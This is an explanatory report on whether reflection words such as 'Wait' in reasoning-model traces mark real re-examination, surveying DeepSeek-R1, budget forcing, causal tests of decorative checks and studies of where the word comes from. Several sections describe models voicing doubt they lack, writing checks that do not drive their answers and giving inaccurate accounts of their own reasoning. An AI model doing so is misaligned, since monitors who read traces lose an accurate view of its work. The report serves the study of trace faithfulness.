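# Performative deliberation: whether forced or rewarded reflection words make language models re-examine their answers

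## Reflection words and how models come to write them

Performative deliberation is text that reads as though a language model were re-examining its work when it is not. It is studied in reasoning models, which are large language models that write out their working before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words and often contains phrases like "Wait, let me check". In a person's notes, these phrases would signal a second look. Whether they do in a model's trace is disputed, and the answer matters to anyone who reads traces to judge how far to trust the result.

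Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, describe a trace as a series of chunks, each with its own answer, and note that models often continue after reaching a first result. An answer inside the trace is a candidate answer. Words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" tend to appear between chunks, and a word or phrase that signals a second look in this way is a reflection marker.

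A model can use the same reflection word for what seem to be different purposes within one trace. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints a trace in which a model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model divides 3 by 0, writes "Wait, division by zero? That's undefined", and works around the problem to reach the correct answer, (3, π/2). It then writes "Wait a minute", says it will visualise the point, and later writes "But wait, just to make sure". The answer doesn't change. The model wrote the first "wait" in response to a real difficulty, but the later ones may have been either checks or a habit of style.

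### How a trace comes about

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program running the model gives it the question and everything it has written so far. Each position in this text has a list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer of the network updates using information from earlier positions. By the last layer, the hidden state at the final position contains information from the question and the working so far, and the network uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

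Once a model writes "wait", the word becomes part of the input to every later step, as does all the text it has written, so earlier text can influence what follows. For example, later steps can use a subtotal written early on. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect long traces to help because later computation can build on intermediate results. A "wait" contains no such result, but it could still steer the text, since a check or a correction often follows the word in the material a model learned from. However, the model can give an earlier sentence almost no weight, and a reader of the trace cannot see which sentences it used.

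Zhu and colleagues compared hidden states from the position just before a "wait" with those at the same punctuation marks where no "wait" followed. The two groups separated clearly in the deeper layers, even in a model that hardly ever writes the word unprompted, so the word does not appear at random. But the difference may mean either that the model has detected a possible error or only that "wait" usually comes in such places.

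### Two ways of training

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model mainly by two methods, often combined. In one, fine-tuning on traces, they adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token in finished traces, which usually come from a stronger model. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model, and 26 minutes of training on 16 processors. By their own grading, only 53.6% of those traces reached a correct answer. They kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than its results.

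Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no model traces to copy. The model attempts the same question several times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sampled 16 attempts per question and scored each attempt *i* against its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

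If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and the format, which required the model to put its working between the proper markers, so the reward did not depend on the steps themselves. A "wait" in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit whether it helped correct the calculation or had no effect.

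### The "aha moment"

The method became famous through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on traces (a recipe now known as zero-RL). Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek also published part of a trace from an intermediate version. Halfway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink, and called it an aha moment for the researchers too.

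The printed example shows less than its reputation suggests. After the interjection, the model squares both sides of the equation, as it had the first time, and the excerpt ends before any corrected answer. A reader cannot tell from the excerpt whether the first attempt contained a mistake.

DeepSeek's counts are better evidence of a change. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. A wider list of ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over the run, but that list includes "but" and "however", which often have other uses. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, around when "wait" spiked, and reports that responses became much longer at that point.

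The phrase "aha moment" remained in use. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built on rebus puzzles, still traces the practice of discussing "wait" and explicit reconsideration as aha moments to DeepSeek. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) sets three conditions for an aha moment on a given problem at a given stage of training: all earlier versions of the model must have mostly failed on the problem, those versions must rarely have switched strategy mid-trace, and traces with a switch at that stage must succeed more often than traces overall. In over a million traces from models trained for the study, about 6.3% contained a switch of any kind, and switches seldom improved accuracy. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1-Zero, so the result does not establish what happened in DeepSeek's own run. It does show that a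 switch of strategy, even one that includes "wait", can occur without the insight implied by the phrase.

The most common marker is "wait". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the finished model's reasoning, lists "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of reconsideration. Zhu and colleagues found that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflection instances they detected in outputs from a small relative of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, working on 500 competition mathematics problems. But they detected reflection with a list of 17 terms, nearly all variants of "recheck", "rethink" and "reconsider", which left out "hmm" and "alternatively". Wang and colleagues built their list from the words one model used most often, and it includes "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "maybe" and "now". "Wait" would surely make up a smaller share of the instances detected with a list like that.

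### Forced, rewarded, inherited

A reflection marker can get into a trace by three routes, and they differ in what the word is evidence of.

A reflection word may be forced. In budget forcing, a technique from Muennighoff and colleagues, a program blocks the marker that would end the trace and appends "Wait" instead. Because the model did not choose "Wait", the word is not evidence of the model's state just before it, and only the text that follows can be informative.

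A reflection word may be rewarded, as in R1-Zero's training, where the word became more common because attempts containing it tended to score well. That correlation could arise because the model's checks worked, or because the word appeared alongside something else that worked, such as longer calculation.

A model may also inherit the word from its training data. DeepSeek reports, for example, that to train the finished DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote R1-Zero traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of them the same way. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that included reflection and verification. It says it did so mainly for product reasons, because users find such reasoning more engaging, and it acknowledges that the style may win "unwarranted trust". It also says the vivid patterns primarily reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". DeepSeek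 then fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning traces.

The model behind the 97% figure is the smallest of those six. It had no reinforcement learning of its own, so it inherited its frequent use of "wait". R1-Zero is not a pure example of learning such words through reward, because DeepSeek says the base model's original training text already contained a significant volume of reasoning traces. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked "wait" through 120 versions of various models and found that it mostly comes from training data, and that reinforcement learning can then multiply its use or eliminate it.

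### What would count as re-examination

A model may have copied the habit of checking along with reflection words, so the origin of these words does not determine what they do now. Re-examination here means processing that tests an earlier step or answer and would change the outcome if it found an error. A model that checks a correct sum and leaves it unchanged may therefore have checked it properly. A model can also change the outcome without finding an error, as when it abandons a correct answer.

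One undisturbed trace can therefore rarely settle the matter, so researchers have to insert an error and observe how the model continues. Kou and colleagues prepared two copies of the opening steps of a solution, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, let the model continue both, and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. In one openly released model, after reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of those without. In that model, the word is connected with mistakes, though loosely. However, the test does not record whether the model went on to repair the error, and it misses cases where a model corrects itself without any such word, which Kou and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

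### Three ways of falling short

One reason some researchers doubt reflective text is that it leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight models, calls a reflection corrective if it turns a wrong candidate answer into a right one, and confirmatory if it leaves the candidate as it was. Over 90% of the reflections in the study were confirmatory. That category includes both sound checks of right answers and failed checks of wrong ones, so many of these reflections could still be sound checks.

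Another criticism is that the reflection has no causal effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it has minimal causal effect on the model's answer, and true thinking if it affects the answer. They alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. This test alone would underrate checks, because checking a correct result is redundant. So they repeat the measurement with the numbers in all the preceding steps altered as well, which gives a working check errors to correct. In one of their examples, the self-check is correct but the model still gives the wrong answer that the altered steps lead to. In another, the model follows the check and answers correctly.

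The remaining complaint is that models express doubt they do not have. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a trace performative when the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. They estimate that confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations.

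These failings can come apart, as a short invented trace shows:

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 × 24 = 408. Wait, let me check that. 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408. Yes, the answer is 408.

The text shows only that the reflection is confirmatory. Three models could produce this same trace word for word and still respond differently if a researcher changed 68 to 58, making the candidate answer 398, and let them continue. One recalculates, gets 408 and answers 408. Its check was genuine in the original run too, although it changed nothing there. Another writes out the same recalculation, including 408, but still answers 398, so its check is decorative. A third writes that 24 × 7 is 158 and so "confirms" 398. Its check affects the answer by reinforcing the mistake, but doesn't test it.

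A model's doubt about its answer can vary independently of whether it tests that answer. A probe might read 408 with near certainty before the word "Wait", in which case the word signals doubt that isn't there. The same model might still catch the altered 58 every time, much as a pilot runs through a checklist without expecting to find anything wrong. Boppana and colleagues would count its trace as performative, but it is not performative deliberation as defined at the start of this report, because the model is testing its answer.

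The opposite combination occurs in a real trace from Muennighoff and colleagues. Their model counted the letter r in "raspberry" one letter at a time, skipped an r near the end and got 2. When it was about to stop, the program appended "Wait", and the model recounted and answered 3. The recount corrected the error, but "Wait" did not express any doubt on the model's part, because the program had written it. In its reply, the model attributed its first answer to "a quick reading of the word", though the trace shows a slow count that missed a letter.

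## Three views of what a reflection word does

In the raspberry trace, a program wrote "Wait" and the model then found the letter it had missed. Researchers defend versions of three views about what such a word does. The first is that the word prompted the recount. The second is that most such words lead to no correction, and that models write them mainly because training left them with the habit. The third is that the word itself hardly matters, because the model could have recounted just as well after "Rereading the question".

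### The word does work

On the functional view, reflection words help a model find and fix its errors. Because a check often follows "Wait" in a model's training text, adding the word should make a check more likely. Muennighoff and colleagues append it "to encourage the model to reflect on its current generation". The word then acts much like an instruction in the prompt, and it can do so even if the model had no doubt beforehand.

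The functional view also relies on the length of the reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues expect extra computation to help more when it is sequential, with later work depending on earlier work, than when a model makes many independent attempts in parallel and takes the majority answer.

Checks that miss half of all errors could still be very valuable. In an invented example, a solution has 50 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of an error, and any unrepaired error makes the answer wrong. The model succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step falls to 1%, and the probability of success rises to 0.99^50, or about 61%.

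*DeepSeek-R1* adds an argument from training. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero partly because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification. Traces still became longer and more reflective, although the reward covered only the answer and its format. DeepSeek concludes that the model developed these strategies because it had "the right incentives". This is a selection argument. Training did not reward reflection directly, so if it became common, it presumably helped attempts succeed.

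The weak point is that training rewards a useless "wait" in a successful attempt as much as a useful one. The functional view does not require every "wait" to be useful, however. DeepSeek itself reports that R1 still overthinks simple questions, continuing to reason without improving the answer.

### The word is mostly performance

The performance view starts from the same outcome reward but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the reward does not tie the doubt a model expresses to any doubt in the model. If a model has settled on the right answer, writes "Wait, I'm not sure" and then gives that answer anyway, it earns the full reward. It would earn no more by leaving the phrase out.

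A model can learn reflection words by imitation without learning to check its answers. A stronger model may have written "wait" in its trace because it had run into a difficulty. A student model trained on that trace can predict the word fairly well by learning where it usually appears, such as right after a result. Recognising the difficulty would improve its predictions further, so imitation can also teach real checking.

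Models do get better at mathematics when they train on reflective traces, but *First Try Matters* finds that nearly all of the gain is in the first candidate answer, with very little coming from later corrections. The paper hypothesizes that traces with more reflection show the model several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new problems at the first attempt. Reflection could then be useful in training data even if it does little when the model writes it. The experiments support this explanation less firmly than the finding about where the gain lies. That finding is still enough to show that a benefit from training on reflection is not evidence that reflecting improves a model's answers.

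Zhao and colleagues give a causal version of the performance view, in which a model can write out a correct check but compute its answer from something else. In about half of these cases at best, they could make the model use the check by adjusting its hidden states at that step, without changing the check's text. The text alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the check.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro are sceptical for a different reason. They describe mid-trace changes of strategy as "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". A model that is losing its way changes course, and a model that is losing its way is often wrong, so changes of course go with failure. This doesn't sit comfortably with the picture of a model that knows its answer and merely acts out some doubt. One model is too sure to need a check and the other too lost to benefit from one. Both could exist, but evidence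 for one isn't evidence for the other.

One of their results favours the functional view. When they asked models the same question again with an added cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on mathematics rose by about eight percentage points. They conclude that models can benefit from reconsidering when something outside the model triggers it, even though spontaneous changes of strategy seldom help.

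### An uncooperative speaker

Boppana and colleagues explain the mismatch between text and belief with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice argued that conversation works because people expect one another to cooperate. He divided this expectation into four maxims: speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).

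Listeners use these expectations to infer what a speaker hasn't said. If a colleague says "Wait, let me check that", a listener infers some doubt, because a cooperative speaker who was certain would normally just give the answer.

Boppana and colleagues argue that the same inference fails with a reasoning model. A monitor, meaning a person, program or second model that reads the trace to judge the work, is at best a cooperative listener to a model that is not a cooperative speaker. Training rewards the model's answers, so it communicates well only where doing so happens to help it answer correctly.

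Following the maxims of Relation and Quality usually helps a model earn an outcome reward, since irrelevant or unsupported steps tend to lead to wrong answers. Following Quantity and Manner usually doesn't, because the reward doesn't penalize needless words or obscure passages. One would therefore expect traces to stay on topic and contain few blatant falsehoods, but to run too long and be slow to show that the model has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues report roughly this pattern.

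Their treatment of Quality seems too generous to reflection words. A model's answer will probably suffer if it writes that 24 × 7 is 158, but need not suffer if it writes "I'm not sure about this" when it is sure. The reward favours true statements about the problem, but it doesn't depend on whether the model truthfully reports its own confidence, which is what a reflection word appears to express. The argument from Grice may therefore apply more strongly to these words than its authors claim.

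Boppana and colleagues say the argument does less to explain post-hoc rationalisation, where a model gives plausible reasons that did not determine its answer. They also acknowledge that developers use more complicated rewards than the argument assumes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one that bears directly on Manner. In training the finished R1, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its trace in one language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the trace more readable. A model's failure to cooperate therefore depends partly on what its developers choose to reward.

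### Word and checking come apart

The separability view holds that a model can check its answer without writing a reflection word and can write the word without checking. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, call the words "surface cues rather than reliable proxies" for reflection. In one of their examples, a program blocks a list of reflection words while a model works on a problem about apples. The model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem, and corrects its answer from 170 to 350. The checks that models ignored in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues are examples of reflection words without checking.

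Yu and colleagues think the words still influence how a model lays out its reasoning and which solutions it is likely to try, but not which problems it can solve. Their evidence comes from sampling many answers to each question. In some settings, banning the words made a single answer less likely to be right but raised the chance that at least one of 16 was right, although a wider spread of guesses could also raise that chance. Single answers were also generally more accurate when they banned reflection words than when they banned random or equally common words. They take this to mean that reflection words have a particular role in organising visible reflection, which partly agrees with the functional view.

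Kou and colleagues apply to reflection words the concept of grammaticalization, which in historical linguistics describes how an ordinary word turns into a grammatical marker. The word becomes more frequent, settles into a fixed position and loses some of its form. English "going to", for example, came to mark the future and was shortened to "gonna". "Wait" could likewise begin as a response to a difficulty and end up as a way of opening a sentence.

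Kou and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning would weaken the word's link to errors. In the model where they tested this, the link held, though the word also became more common after correct steps. They conclude that the word's value as evidence belongs to the checkpoint, which is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. One can express that value as a ratio:

evidential weight = P(word | error) / P(word | no error)

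For the trained model described earlier, the ratio is 73.7% to 25.4%, or about 2.9. If the ratio were 1, the word would be no help in detecting errors. Some accurate models almost never write "wait", so its absence from their output is no sign that the work is sound.

The separability view's claim that the ratio varies is hard to refute because it fits almost any result. Measuring the ratio in several models and on several kinds of task would make the claim testable. If the ratio were much the same in all of them, the word would have a stable meaning, and this part of the view would be wrong.

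### Dividing the cases by difficulty

Boppana and colleagues treat performative reasoning as an interaction between a model and the difficulty of its task, so their account does not fit neatly under any one of these views. On questions that mostly require recall, they find that the model settles on an answer early but keeps writing as if undecided, as the performance view would predict. On graduate-level science questions, the model's confidence follows the text more closely, as one would expect if the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Difficulty also depends on the model, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a large one remembers.

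Boppana and colleagues are less sceptical of reflective phrases than their title, *Reasoning Theater*, might suggest. In one model, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent per step in traces where the model was highly confident throughout. They infer that such moments are usually genuine. However, confident traces still contained some, and a difference between whole traces cannot show that a particular "wait" accompanied a change of mind. When they tested whether such moments and changes of mind occurred close together in time, the results were mixed.

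### What each view predicts

Five kinds of test bear on the dispute. The table gives the result one would expect if each view were broadly right.

| Test | Functional view | Performance view | Separability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the words in training | More checking and better answers, up to a point | More of the words, with little or no gain in accuracy | Results depend on whether the model already links the words to checking; the link may weaken |
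| Counting corrections | Reflection repairs a fair share of wrong candidate answers | Reflection repairs few, and final accuracy stays close to first-answer accuracy | The share varies by model and task, and some corrections come without the words |
| Forcing the word | Accuracy rises by more than extra length alone explains | Little gain, or as many answers spoiled as repaired | Gains in some models and tasks only; other phrases may work as well |
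| Banning the word | Accuracy falls, especially on hard problems | Accuracy holds and traces get shorter | Accuracy often holds because checking continues in other words |
| Reading the internal state | The model is unsettled near the word, and its leading answer may change | The model has already settled and stays settled | Both patterns occur, depending on model and task |

If banning a reflection word doesn't reduce accuracy, both the performance view and the separability view can explain the result. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the model still checks its work using different words. Forcing the word also makes the trace longer, so a fair comparison gives the model the same extra length without the word.

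Counting corrections requires some arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the first candidate answer is right, *r* the probability that reflection repairs a wrong one, and *s* the probability that it spoils a right one. Reflection then changes accuracy by:

gain = (1 − p)r − ps

With *p* = 0.9, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.01, the gain is only 2.1 percentage points, even though reflection repairs 30% of the wrong answers. So when first answers are usually right, a small overall gain is compatible with the functional view, and *r* is more informative than the gain. But *r* does not count errors that the model repairs before it reaches a first answer, such as the division by zero in the polar-coordinates trace.

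Readings of the model's internal state also need careful interpretation, because a model can be confident in its answer and still check it properly. A stronger test would be to insert an error into the working and see whether the model's internal answer moves back towards the right one during the check.

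## Whether reinforcement learning invents reflection words

DeepSeek's argument that rewards led R1-Zero to develop reflection depends on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning. If it had already learned to write "wait" from its training text, reinforcement learning may only have strengthened that habit.

### Counting "wait" before and after

Kou and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison for openly released models. They mostly used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and counted every spelling of "wait" in the output. They treated the word as nearly absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. Models that use it habitually typically write it three to five times per 1,000 tokens.

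Kou and colleagues found 18 usable zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word "wait". (A base model has been trained to continue text but not further trained to answer questions.) The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs, although accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the most accurate models in the group, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflection words didn't take its place. In the runs they trained themselves on mathematics models, Kou and colleagues searched for sentences that opened with a word from a list of reflection words, and nearly all the sentences they found opened with "however".

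| Model | Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Kou and colleagues' own 7B run | Zero-RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL on Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, from Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
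| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL on a base with the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL on a base with the word | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The accuracy gains probably overstate how much these models learned about reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B starts at 10.8% in one row and 35.8% in another because the prompts differed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was given only the question, whereas Kou and colleagues measured 16.9% with a prompt template and different sampling settings. Much of the rise to 76.0% may therefore come from the model adapting to the template. Still, a model that scores 91.4% while almost never using "wait" doesn't need the word to do well on these problems.

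Kou and colleagues excluded released models that scored less than half of their published accuracy in the new evaluation, or that hit the length limit on a fifth or more of their answers. They added this rule after the first such models had scored badly, but it makes little difference to the result. Without it, the word stays nearly absent in 22 of 23 runs.

The one exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The word also appeared under other sampling settings, at rates from 0.14 to 0.37. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in the base, since the Qwen team describes a late stage of pretraining with more reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data included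 reasoning traces. But the base can't be the whole explanation, because when Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to it, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03. They ran this only once.

The exception is less surprising than it looks, because reinforcement learning can make even a rare word more common. Suppose each training step samples 16 attempts at each of 128 questions, with 1,000 tokens per attempt. In those roughly 2 million tokens, a model like the General-Reasoner base would write "wait" about five times. If the attempts containing it succeeded clearly more often than the rest, training could make the word more common with each step. In nearly all the runs, the word did not become more common. Either it gave these models no reliable advantage, or so few attempts among 2,048 provided too weak a signal.

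### Where the word comes from

Training on reasoning traces has a very different effect. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on traces from a base without "wait", 13 acquired the word, and the median rate across all 14 was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The threshold for acquiring it was 0.5 per 1,000, ten times the one for the zero-RL runs. The difference would be larger with a shared threshold, since none of the 18 zero-RL runs meets 0.5 and all 14 fine-tuned models meet 0.05.

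The fourteenth model, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was fine-tuned on responses from an updated DeepSeek-R1. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, yet it opens sentences with "but" 98 times and with "perhaps" 28 times. Kou and colleagues take this to mean that a student model picks up whichever markers its training traces contain.

The cleanest comparison is between two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning and almost never writes "wait", while DeepSeek's distilled 32B model learned from R1's traces and writes it more than three times per 1,000 tokens. Their scores on MATH-500 are within two points of each other.

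A base model can also acquire the word before fine-tuning. The developers of OLMo-3, a fully open model, released versions from throughout its training, so Kou and colleagues could trace when the word became common. Its rate never exceeded 0.04 during the main pretraining, then jumped to 4.03 in mid-training, a later stage in which developers train the model on a more selective mix of text. OLMo-3's mix included reasoning traces. Human annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses from this stage to be reflective.

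This evidence is observational. It shows when in training the word appeared but not which documents models learned it from, and the models being compared differ in more than whether their training data included traces. Mid-training also raised OLMo-3's accuracy from almost zero to 35.7%, so a lot besides its vocabulary changed at that stage. But the same pattern appears in several model families, and the Nemotron case fits copying much better than a general growth in ability.

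### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

Reinforcement learning can make a base model use a reflection word more often if the model already produces it. In the released OLMo-3 RL-Zero run, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. The size of the increase depends heavily on the conditions. The rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on grade-school word problems, but only from 0.03 to 0.22 on science questions with worked examples in the prompt.

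The share of "wait" occurrences written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma, also fell from 88.9% at the start to 37.5% by the end. Sentences that opened with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and repetitions like "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common per occurrence. On one problem that several versions solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final version 36 times, in traces of roughly similar length. The base model used it to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final version also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

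That looks like a word losing its meaning, although its link to mistakes held in the error-insertion test described earlier.

Reinforcement learning does not always multiply the rate of reflection words. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own recipe, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value after 400 steps, while the released run had reached 1.58 times at the same step. Their recipe left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but restoring a small penalty gave an ambiguous result, and they did not establish which difference between the recipes matters. In OLMo-3 Think, where reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning on traces, the rate rose only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.5.

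### Planting the word

Kou and colleagues trained a model to write "wait" rather than comparing released models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't use the word, on 512 short, correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They predicted in advance that reinforcement learning would increase this rate.

After 400 steps, the model did not write "wait" once in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

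Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the word itself, though shorter responses could also have explained its decline. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and so received no reward, which would have pushed the model towards shorter answers and fewer interjections. Average response length did fall, from 2,466 tokens to 767. They therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished. The word's rate still fell to 0.0003 times its earlier level, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

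A parallel version used the same traces with "Next," in place of "Wait,". Under the longer limit, this model reached 66.6% accuracy and never wrote "wait" after training, so the gain doesn't depend on the word. But under the shorter limit, reinforcement learning also removed 88% of the planted "Next,". Much of the loss of "wait" may therefore reflect how training treats any lightly planted sentence opener, though "wait" declined more than the neutral one.

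The experiment refutes the idea that outcome rewards reinforce "wait" whenever a model already uses it, but it does not show that checking is useless in reinforcement learning. The model learned the word from short traces that made equally good sense with "Next," in its place, so it had little chance to learn to use "wait" in response to an error. The fine-tuned model also fell into repetitive loops in about a fifth of its responses at the longer limit. If "wait" tended to lead into those loops, that could explain why training removed it.

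### Reflection in base models

Kou's result may seem to contradict studies from 2025 that found that base models already reflect. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and found some self-reflection in nearly all the models. The important case was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

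The studies seem to conflict mostly because they counted different things. Liu and colleagues searched for phrases like "recheck", "think again" and "double-check", but left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They had a language model confirm each case, and counted a question if any of eight responses contained reflection. A Qwen model that occasionally writes "let me recheck" would count as reflective in their study and as free of "wait" in the one by Kou and colleagues. Reflection can also look rare under a stricter count. Zhu and colleagues found it in only about 0.6% of cases when they tested a pretrained model on MATH-500.

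This suggests that reinforcement learning more likely increased R1-Zero's use of "wait" than introduced the word. Its base model already wrote "wait" at least sometimes, and that model's training text included many reasoning traces. Nobody has published the base model's rate on Kou's measure, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the added reflection came with more accurate answers. They sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, but a model may still reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, which could hide a benefit of reflection.

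A base model may be able to correct errors even if it rarely says that it is doing so. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this on 40 versions of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, taken from different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each version a problem with a flawed solution, appended "Wait,", and let it continue. They used six sets of tasks, which made 240 pairings of a version with a task set. The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of these pairings, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. This is a very weak test, because a pairing counts after one success among what may be thousands of problems. Accuracy on planted errors, which is more informative, rose steadily with the amount of pretraining.

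The researchers also counted every correct answer as reflection of some kind, even if the model never mentioned the error. A model that ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem afresh would pass. Their comparison of prompts is more useful. With nothing appended, the models still recovered sometimes, and with "Wait, I made a mistake" they did much better. Plain "Wait," fell in between, and its accuracy closely followed a simple mixture:

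accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with nothing appended, without mentioning the error)

Here *e* is the share of responses in which the model then points out the error. If *e* is 40%, accuracy when told is 70% and unprompted accuracy is 20% (all invented values), the result is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. On this account, "Wait," helps only by getting the model to identify the mistake. The researchers treat this as causal evidence, though models may also find it easier to point out errors on problems they can readily solve.

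Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7B base model of OLMo-2 writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. The developers' instruction-tuned versions almost never write it. So this model family rarely produces the word, even though it can make use of it when someone else supplies it. Counting how often the models write "wait" therefore doesn't measure whether they can use it.

### Habits that decide how much training helps

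If reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model already does, the model's earlier habits should affect how much it improves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

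Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked results, abandoned failed approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To find out whether these habits caused the difference in performance, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on puzzle solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

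Llama did just as well when all those example solutions ended in wrong answers. It had evidently learned a way of searching, which the reward could then refine. Length alone did not produce the gain, since Llama stayed at roughly 30–35% when the examples contained placeholder text of the same length. The result with wrong answers fits the decision, described earlier, to keep incorrect traces in s1's training set.

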